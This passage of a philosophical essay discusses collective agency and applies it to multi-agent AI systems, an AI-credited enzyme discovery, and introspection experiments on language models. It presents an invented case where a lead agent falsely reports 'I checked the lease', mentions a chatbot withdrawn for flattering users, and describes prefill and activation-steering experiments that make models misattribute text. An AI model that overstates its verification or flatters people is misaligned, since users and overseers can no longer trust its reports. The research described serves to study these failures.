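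If both players lay down heads, the pair does have intent. When it values two heads at 1 and everything else at 0, laying down two heads is worth 1, flipping one coin and laying down the other as heads is worth ½, and flipping both is worth ¼. Of the nine joint choices, only the four without a flip can be intentional. The result would change if the pair were trying to escape a rival who tried to name both coins and could foresee anything except a flip. The pair would never escape if it flipped neither coin, but it would escape half the time if it flipped one and three-quarters of the time if it flipped both, so flipping both would be its only best choice.

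The comment calls the model extremely simplistic, and the model's test is too easy to pass. Two strangers in different countries who each happened to lay a coin heads up would count as having a joint intention, because some utility function rewards exactly what they did. A better test of whether they were acting together would be to change something, such as the prize for matching, and see whether the two adjusted in a way that made sense for both.

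### Countries as voters

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) build this idea into their definition, which puts the intentional stance in mathematical form. They count a group as one agent when treating it as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does, including after outside changes. Like Kosoy, they notice that an agent that doesn't care about anything fits all behaviour, so they call agency non-trivial only if the agent's strategy changes with its circumstances.

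Jørgensen and colleagues tested the definition on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens of each country vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and loses from the world's total. The researchers then changed how much individual citizens wanted pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that replaced the citizens with five countries, each pursuing a single goal. Their baseline was a forecast that pollution levels would stay the same.

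| How each country decides | Error of the model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves vote, citizens report their preferences, the country picks the level with the highest total benefit, and people pay for the losses their reports cause to others, so citizens do best by reporting honestly. Such a country behaves like one agent because the procedure maximises a single quantity. A country that uses the median vote also behaves almost like one agent, even though the rule simply picks the middle proposal and isn't designed to maximise anything.

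In the random dictatorship, one citizen chosen by lot decides for everybody, and modelling the country as an agent predicts its behaviour worse than assuming that nothing changes. But a permanent dictator would presumably make a country very predictable, since its goals would be the dictator's, so the trouble seems to come from the lottery. A mind whose drives took turns commanding at random would always have a commander but would still be hard to predict as one agent. Someone who decides at night to get up at six, then decides in the morning to stay in bed, is a little like this.

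The simulation favours the definition somewhat, because the countries' assumed goals have the same mathematical form as the citizens'. The paper presents the simulation as an illustration rather than evidence about real countries.

Jørgensen and colleagues also show that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has. In an actor-critic system, a common design for AI that learns by trial and error, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic aims only at accurate predictions, and the actor only at high ratings. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the two together are equivalent to a single agent that aims at the reward itself. The actor gives the critic no orders, and the critic only supplies ratings, so it would be hard to say which commands.

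### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, starts with agents that already have goals and asks how they would agree to become one agent. The standard answer in economics is that the merged agent should maximise a weighted average of its members' utilities. In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and value every extra slice equally. Whoever has more weight in the average gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so even a tiny bribe could change its decision.

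Critics replied that Alice and Bob could both benefit from the merger. The merged agent would give each cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, and neither of them would know in advance who that would be. Ngo answered that this would tempt both to lie about their costs and tempt the loser to leave once the winner was known. The merger is efficient as long as everyone is honest and stays in it, but Ngo doesn't think agents can count on either condition.

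So he suggests that agents bargain over a *procedure* and choose one that each does best by following. He calls the result coalitional agency. His simplest example is the rule for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. (Even this doesn't fully prevent scheming, since a cutter who knows that the chooser loves cherries can put them all on a small piece.) For a whole mind, he proposes that sub-agents bet against each other to form predictions, bid for control to choose actions, and vote to settle values. Such a procedure should discourage false votes like Judge B's on the deadline.

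Ngo admits that such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own. He hopes that the odds in the betting market could count as the coalition's beliefs and the results of the votes as its goals, but he describes the work as vague and tentative. His hope might fail because the results of separate votes may contradict each other, as in the example of the three judges.

He also prefers "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical" because he thinks it is closer to the idea of a "scale-free" theory, one that applies in the same way at every level. He points out that a theory of three layers with three different jobs is hierarchical but not scale-free. Coalitions, by contrast, divide into smaller coalitions, as an alliance divides into countries and a country into provinces. Kulveit also wants a scale-free theory, so they disagree more about the name than about the theory.

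### When every part gains

A coalition should be more stable if every member is better off inside it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, work out when this is possible. They describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, and assume that its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, so it favours outcomes it considers more probable. They combine agents by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to 100%. They then compare each agent's expected utility under the combined probabilities with its expected utility under its own.

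An invented example shows how every part of a person can gain. Two parts both strongly favour dinner with friends this evening and disagree only about the alternatives, staying at home and going for a run.

| | Dinner | Home | Run | Expected utility for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.358 |
| Second part alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.358 |
| Ordinary average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |
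| Geometric average | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 |

The geometric average of 9% and 1% is 3%, the square root of their product. That leaves 90%, 3% and 3%, and rescaling these to total 100% gives the last row. Both parts gain because combining them this way makes the outcome they agree on more likely. With the ordinary average, both lose because each gives up some of its second choice for something it hardly wants.

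Lee and colleagues prove that the ordinary average can never benefit some agents without harming others, and note that it amounts to a random dictatorship. With only two outcomes, even the geometric average can't help everyone if the agents disagree. If one part gives dinner a probability of 90% and the other gives it 60%, the combined probability lies in between, and the part that wanted dinner more is worse off. With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain, as in the example, but for some sets of agents no choice of weights makes this possible.

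An agent can also benefit as a whole without all of its parts benefiting. Someone may be better off in a hard-working team even though their wish to sleep is satisfied less. This matters for Kulveit's contrast because an agent could cooperate happily with its colleagues while ruling its own parts as a dictator.

None of this applies to drives unless an agent favours what it predicts. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that language models learn by raising the probability they give to the text they are trained on. But a person who dreads failing an exam may think failure very likely without wanting it.

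Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent, described in their way, can be split into any number of different sub-agents whose geometric average equals the original. So we learn nothing about a person from being able to describe them as a society. Evidence for real sub-agents has to come from elsewhere, such as Kulveit's test of whether treating the parts as agents improves our predictions.

Lee and colleagues show that if a helpful part gains weight while the behaviour of the whole stays almost the same, either other helpful parts must lose weight or an opposing part must gain it. They connect this with reports that training a language model to be kind can make it easier to bring out a hostile character. They caution that the parts in their mathematics need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real model.

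### A commander or a procedure

None of these theories requires a commander. The court that derives its verdict from two votes and the country that picks the median proposal both reach a consistent answer by following a procedure, without anyone giving orders. Korsgaard's constitution, which assigns a role to each part, is also such a procedure.

A permanent commander can also make a society consistent, as judge A could if the others always deferred to A. But this explains the court's unity by A's. If a self is one agent because a single part rules it, we still have to explain what makes that part one agent, and if the explanation is another ruler inside it, we have returned to the homunculus. A procedure doesn't raise this problem, because it can unite parts into one agent without being an agent itself.

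Somebody might still have to run the group's decision procedure. List and Pettit describe a group that takes a trial vote, checks the result against its earlier decisions, and reconsiders if they conflict. Checking for conflicts is routine work that, by Dennett's method, a theorist could assign to simple mechanisms. Deciding which view to give up is harder to make routine. If the group always leaves that decision to the same member, that member is in effect its commander.

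Nietzsche ties the commander to the word "I", but the court shows that whoever speaks for a group need not command it. Suppose judge B presides and, after the honest vote, reads out, "We find that the builder owes damages." B voted against this verdict and ordered nobody to reach it, but he uses "we" correctly because he is speaking for the court. The part of a person that says "I" may likewise announce a decision that it neither made nor wanted. If it then feels that it gave the order, something other than the procedure must explain that feeling.

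## Who acts in an AI system made of a lead agent and sub-agents?

In some AI systems, a program called the lead agent takes a user's question, divides the work among other programs called sub-agents, and writes the answer that the user reads. Each program runs a large language model, a network trained to predict text, and can search the web, open files and use other software. The lead agent is the commander, which both gives the orders and reports the result, and the sub-agents are its executors. Engineers can read every order and reply in such a system, but nobody can do the same for a person.

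### How a lead agent divides the work

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic built a system of this kind for web research, which it describes in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. The lead agent first plans how to answer the user's question. It saves the plan separately, because the system cuts off its working text after 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then creates sub-agents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits to the task. The sub-agents search at the same time, each with its own working text, and send back condensed findings. The lead agent can then order more research. When it has enough, it compiles the report, and another agent adds the citations.

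In early versions, the lead agent gave poor orders. When it gave only a short instruction, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one sub-agent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic's sub-agents couldn't ask what a vague order meant, as a civil servant can ask a minister, because the lead agent waited for them to finish and couldn't steer them in the meantime. They also couldn't coordinate with each other.

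The lead agent also knew little about what the sub-agents did, because it saw their summaries and not the pages they had read. Nietzsche thought that a ruler's ignorance of its subjects helps it to rule. Anthropic's design depends on a similar ignorance, since the lead agent can answer a question too big for one working text only because most of the material never reaches it. But details get lost when sub-agents pass their findings to the lead agent. Anthropic compares this to a game of telephone and recommends that sub-agents save some of their work in files and send the lead agent only a reference.

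On Anthropic's own research tests, this system did 90.2% better than a single agent running the same model as the lead. For example, when asked to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the single agent failed after a slow, step-by-step search, while the lead agent split up the list and succeeded. But much of the gain may come from reading more, and little from command. Systems with several agents use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Measuring what command adds would require comparing the system with undirected agents that read just as much.

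"Command" and "obey" fit these programs better than they fit drives. A drive for warmth can't understand an order, but a sub-agent can restate its instruction, misread it, or reply that it can't carry it out. Describing the system this way doesn't commit the homunculus fallacy, because engineers built it from parts that can each plan and write, and training explains how the parts came to do so. Someone would commit the fallacy only by explaining the lead agent's own planning as the work of a smaller planner inside it.

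### Managers in a maze

Researchers built systems of commanders and executors long before language models existed. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described a program that used several levels of managers to learn its way around a maze. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that bring a reward. The top manager was responsible for the whole maze, the managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down. A manager could, for instance, order the one below it to move to a neighbouring region or search the current one.

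Dayan and Hinton's managers reward obedience. Suppose a manager sends its subordinate to the north-west quarter, but the goal lies in the south-east. The subordinate gets its full reward for reaching the north-west, although the manager has failed. If the subordinate goes south-east instead and happens to find the goal, it gets nothing. Without this rule, a subordinate would learn to disobey whenever its manager had chosen badly, and the manager could never find out which of its orders were good.

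Each manager also receives information about the maze only at the level of detail at which it gives orders. This includes whether its subordinate completed the task and how much effort that took, but not which steps the subordinate chose. The subordinate has no information about its manager's goal. With these restrictions, the program explored the maze more efficiently than a learner without levels.

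A feudal order begins as an arbitrary label, and the subordinates learn what it calls for from the rewards that follow. In Riccardi's account of the drives, parts control each other but nothing can count as disobedience. Feudal orders fill this gap because they specify what should happen and the subordinates can fail to do it, yet neither party has to recognise anyone's authority. A mind that worked like this would need a reward. One candidate is the enjoyment that Nietzsche says the obeying parts take in overcoming obstacles, though he doesn't give it this role.

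A feudal system also judges the manager and the subordinate separately. If the subordinate is sent to the north-west and gets there, but the goal is elsewhere, the subordinate has succeeded and the manager has failed. Nietzsche thought the word "I" prevents people from drawing this distinction in their own case.

### A failure that the lead agent reports as a success

A lead agent can take credit for work that nobody did. In an invented example, a town asks an AI system whether its library can open on Sundays within a budget of £25,000 a year, and the lead agent gives orders to three sub-agents.

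| Order | What the sub-agent did | What the lead agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cost of staff | Found it | £18,000 |
| Find the cost of heating and lighting | Found it | £4,000 |
| Check whether the lease allows Sunday opening | Read the lease, but could not open an annex that forbids it | "No restriction found" |

The lead agent then writes: "I checked the costs and the lease. The library can open on Sundays for £22,000, which is within the budget."

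The lead agent had given the right orders, and it could truthfully have told the town that somebody had ordered a check of the lease. But it knew only that a message had come back with the words "No restriction found", and it claimed that the lease had no such restriction and that "I" had checked. The sub-agent's working text included an error message about the annex, but the sub-agent left it out of its summary, so the lead agent never saw it.

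Nietzsche explained claims like "I checked" by the pleasure of success, but here the sub-agent's summary is enough to explain the mistake. Its three words could mean that the lease contained no restriction or only that the pages that opened contained none, and the lead agent had no reason to suspect a difference. If the lead agent was at fault, it was in the instructions it gave. It could have asked for a copy of the lease or a list of the pages the sub-agent had read. It could also have written "a sub-agent found no restriction" instead of "I checked".

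Small risks of this kind add up. If each sub-task has a 5% chance of failing unnoticed, and the failures are independent, three sub-tasks will all be free of such failures about 86% of the time and ten about 60% of the time. The lead agent's report may sound equally confident in every case.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues found that seven open-source systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They traced the failures to poor specification and design, to agents working at cross purposes, and to missing or inadequate checks on the results. Each system was tested on its own set of tasks, so the percentages don't show which was best, and current models are far stronger than the ones these systems ran on. The causes are likely to persist even if the failure rates fall. A more capable sub-agent would be less likely to leave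 out the annex, but the lead agent would still depend on what the sub-agent included.

### Predicting the false report

Who told the town that the library could open depends on which parts of the system count as agents. One way to decide, based on Dennett's intentional stance, is to find the level at which ascribing beliefs and goals best predicts what the system does. This test has the advantage that people can apply it without settling what, if anything, goes on inside a language model.

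We can often predict the system best by treating it as one agent that wants to answer the town's question. If the town asks about Saturdays instead, we can predict that the orders, the searches and the report will all change accordingly, without knowing how many sub-agents there are. But this method fails in the case of the lease. A single agent that wanted to give a correct answer, and had seen the error message, would have mentioned the annex. To predict the false report, we have to treat the lead agent and the sub-agent as two agents with different information.

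Someone who relies on the intentional stance can accept both results and say that agency lies at different levels for different purposes. This is reasonable for an engineer but less satisfactory for the town. The town wants to know who misled it, and on this view the answer depends on what the town was hoping to predict.

### Seven capacities

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, start from what a system can do. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities:

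1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviour available to it;
2. having goals and using its resources to pursue them;
3. working out how valuable each available action is likely to be;
4. choosing and starting an action on that basis;
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring them;
6. learning when results differ from expectations;
7. doing all this more or less without outside control.

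Each capacity comes in degrees. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start itself when the floor gets dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both are agents of a modest sort. A grain of sand might follow the same path as the larva, but only because a current carried it. They call the seven capacities a "functional kind", meaning that together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and as circumstances change.

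This explains why treating some things as agents predicts their behaviour, which the intentional stance leaves unexplained. It also gives a fairly definite result for the library. The lead agent and the sub-agents all represent a task, choose actions and adjust to what they find, so each is an agent to some degree. The sub-agents are less autonomous, because the lead agent sets their tasks.

The result is less definite for the whole system. Chai and Railton note that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. In the library system, the lead agent does most of the planning and the sub-agents do most of the looking, so the whole has a fuller set of capacities than any part. It also counts as more autonomous than its sub-agents, since the lead agent's orders come from outside a sub-agent but from inside the system. But we could also include the town clerk who typed the question, and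 the larger system would have still more capacities. The list covers what an agent needs to have, but not how closely the parts that have it must be connected.

In the lease example, the failed connection was part of the fifth capacity. The whole system planned its work but did not monitor it, because the error message never reached the part that could have acted on it.

### The whole as a group agent

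The philosopher Christian List, who wrote *Group Agency* with Pettit, extended their work in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that companies and AI systems raise similar problems because both can pursue goals and affect society without being human. He thinks that under certain conditions AI systems, like companies, could be responsible for what they do. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers had made them able to respond to moral considerations or somebody had accepted liability.

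List compares companies with AI systems in general, but the comparison fits a system of many agents especially well. A company can publish a false statement although none of its employees lied, for example when one employee knew about a fault and told nobody outside the company, and another wrote the statement without knowing about it. In the library example, the sub-agent had the error message but made no claim to the town, and the lead agent made the claim without having the message. Only the whole system both had the message and made the claim, so if anyone misled the town while holding evidence to the contrary, it was the whole system.

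A critic can reply that the message was in the system only as an unread letter is in a house. On List and Pettit's account, a group agent has to form beliefs that respond to evidence, and this evidence could not affect the conclusion. But people also overlook things they have seen, so one lapse doesn't show that the system isn't an agent. If the design regularly caused such messages to be missed, that would be stronger evidence that it isn't one.

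Anthropic's research system is also hard to count as a group agent because the lead agent alone draws the conclusions. The sub-agents don't vote, object to the draft or correct each other. The system is like the court that defers to judge A on every question and so has only A's views. The case for a group agent would be stronger if the sub-agents reviewed the report before the user saw it and the system had to reconcile their objections.

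### The case that nothing in the system acts

Someone could deny that the system or any part of it acts. The town set the goal, Anthropic or another company trained the models, and the programs only worked out the steps to reach the goal. If the clerk cancels the request halfway through, nothing in the system still wants to know about the lease, whereas hunger returns the next day without any request.

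Chai and Railton offer some support for this view. They write that people still specify most of the goals of AI agents from outside, and that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and affect. Nietzsche thought the affect of command was the most important ingredient of willing, so if a lead agent feels nothing when it sends out instructions, it doesn't will anything in his sense, however many programs carry them out.

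A lead agent can still act when someone else sets its goals. Soldiers get their goals from officers and still act when they climb a wall. People also act on hunger, though they didn't choose to be able to get hungry. Chai and Railton point out that AI agents already form their own sub-goals, and that the idea of agency doesn't require somebody else to set the final ones.

Training can also leave a model with lasting tendencies that no user asked for. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that its maker withdrew because it flattered people and had become less useful. It flattered them across conversations, whatever they wanted help with. That tendency is more like a drive in Nietzsche's sense than a goal a user has typed in, though Chai and Railton warn against mistaking it for a real personality. So the claim that all the ends come from outside is too strong, even for present systems.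 The claim that nothing in them feels superior to what must obey is harder to dispute, but it concerns willing, and a thing might act without willing as Nietzsche describes it.

*Behind the Paper*, which introduces an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, proposes spreading agency more widely, across people, AI systems and institutions together. The article examines who takes the initiative, how much the system may decide, who supervises it and who remains responsible. These are good questions for the town to ask before relying on a report about its lease. But even if agency belongs to the whole arrangement, we still need to find out which person or program should have opened the annex.

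### When commander and executor are copies

In Anthropic's 2025 system, the lead agent ran a larger model than the sub-agents, but many systems use the same model throughout. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the result of a protein database search in which every agent ran Claude Mythos 5. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search took 949 sessions, which can be counted as 949 agents or as one.

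In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers considers whether a user is talking to the model itself, the hardware running it, or an instance tied to one conversation. The hardware is a poor candidate because one machine can serve many conversations and one conversation can move between machines. The model is also a poor candidate, since millions of people may be talking to it at once about different things. Chalmers favours the instance. Jonathan Birch is more sceptical in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025). He thinks the impression of one partner who persists through a conversation is an illusion, because the replies come from separate bursts of processing, possibly in different data centres.

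The library example favours counting agents by conversation, at least for working out who knew what. Suppose the lead agent and the sub-agent are copies of one model. One has an error message about the annex in its working text, and the other has a plan and three summaries. If they were a single agent, it would have seen the message and also have had no way of seeing it. Treating them as two agents with the same training but different information avoids this contradiction. Similarly, identical twins with the same upbringing are two people who can know different things.

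For other purposes, the copies behave more like one agent. If a model tends to skim annexes, every copy will too, and retraining the model will change them all. This matters when one copy checks another's work. Suppose a model overlooks a missing annex 10% of the time. If the two copies' mistakes were independent, both would overlook it only 1% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, both would overlook it 10% of the time, and the review would be worthless. Copies probably fall somewhere in between, because they share their training but read different texts. The 949 sessions therefore provide much less independent checking than 949 scientists would.

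A commander also needs no special nature. When the lead agent and sub-agent are copies of the same model, the lead agent isn't stronger, wiser or more strongly motivated. It commands because engineers gave it the lead agent's instructions, and if they swapped the two agents' instructions, the roles would swap too. This is closer to the assigned roles of Korsgaard's constitution than to a struggle between drives in which the strongest wins. It also fits Nietzsche's notes of 1885, where rulers and ruled are the same kind of being, though he thought the boundary between them was always moving, while engineers can keep it fixed.

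The word "I" becomes more ambiguous when a lead agent reports work done by a sub-agent. Suppose the report says "I checked the lease", but only a sub-agent running on the same model opened it. The sentence is false if "I" means the instance that wrote the report, but at least partly true if "I" means the model, since a copy of that model did open the lease. Stating in the report which instance did the checking and what it read would remove the ambiguity.

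### Who found the enzyme system?

The search with 949 sessions led to a public dispute about credit. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats look like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists developed into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the repeats hold guides that direct an enzyme to its target. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and Anthropic's scientists have not shown that its enzyme is active.

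The search had no single lead agent. In one brief, Anthropic's scientists told Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. As Constantin describes it, one agent then planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and sent 19 reports to the scientists. The discovery came from a side investigation, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed repeats that it described as visible "by eye". Before reporting the repeats, it counted them, checked whether any known system looked similar, and searched for earlier papers.

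Dayan and Hinton's managers would not have rewarded a subordinate for following a side path. Anthropic's scientists left the agents free to follow one and gave them most of the credit for the resulting discovery. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists", and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "Claude-led". Journalists repeated the claim. Bassi wrote in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) that the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own.

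In Nietzsche's commonwealth, the governing class takes the credit for what its subjects do. Here the people who gave the order credited Claude, which carried it out. They had less to lose than a minister would, because Anthropic sells Claude, and praise for Claude is also praise for Anthropic. The scientific paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues divides the credit differently. Its title, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, names the agents as the discoverers, but its six authors are all human.

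Other scientists think the humans contributed more than the announcement suggests. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said that such systems are very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". He noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The paper partly supports him. Yoon and colleagues chose to search for reverse transcriptases, knowing that in bacteria these enzymes often come with a partner protein and nearby stretches of RNA, and choosing where to search was part of the discovery. The same team also trained Claude in biology, so some of the team's expertise may have reached the agents before anyone wrote the brief.

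The sharpest challenge came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a Spanish biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports his statement that he had described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. Mestre had used Claude heavily during his doctorate, and his private account held unpublished work on these systems, including draft parts of his dissertation. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, also reports that the Copenhagen team shared its research with Claude. Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment, according to Recul.

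Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he can't prove it did. Recul reports that Mestre finds it more plausible that the search relied on a good deal of existing knowledge and human direction. His work is unpublished, so other scientists can't yet compare the two findings.

The dispute mixes two claims, that Claude was first and that it worked largely alone. If Mestre described the same system in 2022, Claude was not the first to notice it. The agents could still have found it independently, unless Mestre's findings had reached the model or the people directing it, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

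The evidence about the moment of discovery is better. Yoon and colleagues used session records to show that an agent noticed the repeats while reading the DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This supports crediting an executor with noticing the pattern, but it can't show how much the choice of enzyme, the design of the search or the model's training had improved the executor's chances of noticing it. The scientists could measure some of that by rerunning the search with different briefs. If agents also found the system when asked only for unusual genes, with no mention of reverse transcriptases, the humans' choice of where to look would deserve less credit.

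## Can a language model tell what it intended from what was put in its mouth?

Researchers can write a word into a language model's reply, alter the model's earlier internal activity, and ask whether it meant the word. Nobody can run a similar test on a person who says "I meant to do that", because it would require going back and changing what they were thinking a moment earlier to see whether they would still say it.

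It is possible for a language model to tell what it intended from what was put in its mouth because it keeps a record of its own processing. As it reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each word and revises them in a series of steps called layers. It uses the stored numbers for earlier words when it processes later ones. To judge whether a word in its reply was its own, the model could rely on the text alone, as any reader could, or also use this record.

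### "Did you mean to say that?"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude uses the record. The paper first appeared on the company's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025. Lindsey showed Claude an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and asked what word it thought of. Before Claude could answer, Lindsey wrote in a random word, such as "bread", as if it were Claude's reply. Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually said it was an accident.

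Claude could have worked this out from the text, since bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. To test whether its earlier internal activity also mattered, Lindsey recorded Claude's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words, which left a pattern for "bread". Lindsey then repeated the test, adding this pattern to Claude's activity while it read the sentence, before it reached the written-in word. The text was unchanged, but Claude now claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread".

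Claude also explained why the words had come to mind. In one case, its explanation for "bread" was so odd that it backed away from the claim. In another, it confidently gave a more plausible explanation. Neither explanation could be true, because Lindsey had chosen the words at random.

### What the controls rule out

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. The main comparisons were:

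| Pattern added | When Lindsey added it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Claude usually disowned the word |
| The written-in word | While Claude read the sentence | Claude claimed the word more often |
| Another random word | While Claude read the sentence | Less effect than the matching pattern |
| The written-in word | While Claude read the question about whether it meant the word | No similar effect |

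The third row shows that disturbing Claude's activity isn't enough. The pattern has to match the word. The fourth row shows that the pattern also has to come before the word. If Claude had accepted "bread" only because the bread pattern was active when it answered, adding the pattern during the question should have worked too. Lindsey also measured whether Claude could still copy out the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten it.

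Of the nine Claude models that Lindsey compared, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 changed their answers most, and many of the others showed a smaller effect. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the most capable, but the models also differed in their training, so greater capability may not be the reason. Lindsey graphs these rates but gives no percentages. The count is generous because a reply that first claimed the word and then backed away did not count as disowning it.

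The experiment is evidence that Claude's answer depends partly on its earlier internal states and not only on the text. Lindsey suggests that some part of the network checks whether the reply fits what the earlier activity had made likely, which resembles the comparator account of human agency. The experiment doesn't show that Claude feels anything when it accepts or disowns a word, and Lindsey takes no position on whether it does. It also doesn't show that Claude judges its own intentions reliably, since the added pattern led it to make false claims.

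Lindsey wrote "bread" into the reply whether or not the pattern was added, so the pattern also didn't cause the word. It helped to cause the model's claim that the word was its own. Someone who heard only that claim might conclude that a plan to say "bread" had produced the word, which is the kind of mistake Leiter thinks people make about their own will.

### Noticing an added pattern

The success rate of about 20% that later papers often quote from Lindsey's work comes from a different experiment. In it, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might put a "thought" into its network and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the added pattern and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an added pattern, none of the standard Claude models claimed to notice one.

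The two experiments seem to involve different mechanisms. Claude was best at noticing an added pattern when Lindsey inserted it about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Inserting a pattern there did not make Claude accept a written-in word. For that, inserting it just past the halfway point worked best. So the 20% figure is weak evidence of how often Claude can tell what it intended.

Most of the replications concern this second experiment. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated it with large open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. The models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't reliably identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also finds signs of the ability in open models, but reports the criticism that models that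 notice an added pattern can't reliably distinguish it from a comparable change to the text they are reading. They may therefore be detecting that something is odd without recognizing that it is inside them.

Training can improve the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work in which, after a small amount of extra training, models detected added patterns up to 95.5% of the time and named 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on. The 20% is therefore better read as one model's result without such training than as a limit on what models can do.

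### Swapping the record of a request

The closest follow-up to the "bread" experiment is *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the model either an open-ended request, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, or a specific one, such as to describe haggis. When they repeated the open-ended request 50 times, the model kept choosing from a narrow range of foods, which they take as a sign that it settles on a topic before it writes its first word.

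They then asked the model to answer a request and report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. In some trials the model had chosen its own food, and the researchers replaced its stored activity for the open request with its activity for the haggis request. The model then wrongly reported that somebody else had started the answer. The researchers produced this error in all eight subjects they tested, though in some only when they made the swap at certain moments.

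The swap also worked in reverse. The model normally detected an opening about haggis that the researchers had written into its answer to the open request, but it accepted the opening as its own when they swapped in the record of the haggis request. This happened with all five topics they tested. The probability that the model would report a written-in opening fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

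The swap still worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to work out who wrote the opening when asked, instead of keeping track as it writes. While writing, the model is still more certain about the next word when it continues its own text than when it continues another model's. But the internal surprise signal that helps produce this difference had no effect on the verdict.

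These results don't clearly show that the model remembers a *plan*. The swapped record contains the user's request as well as whatever the model planned to say. If the record includes a question about haggis, the model has good reason to find an answer about pizza suspicious, even if it never planned anything. The same doubt applies to Lindsey's pattern for "bread", which came from Claude's activity after a user had asked about bread. Both experiments show that models consult their earlier states, but those states might represent what the user wanted rather than what the model intended.

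### Recognising longer passages

A single odd word is easy to spot, so Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models with longer and more natural passages. They looked for harmless questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games. They then inserted a passage arguing for the other choice into the model's reply and asked the model whether all of the text was its own.

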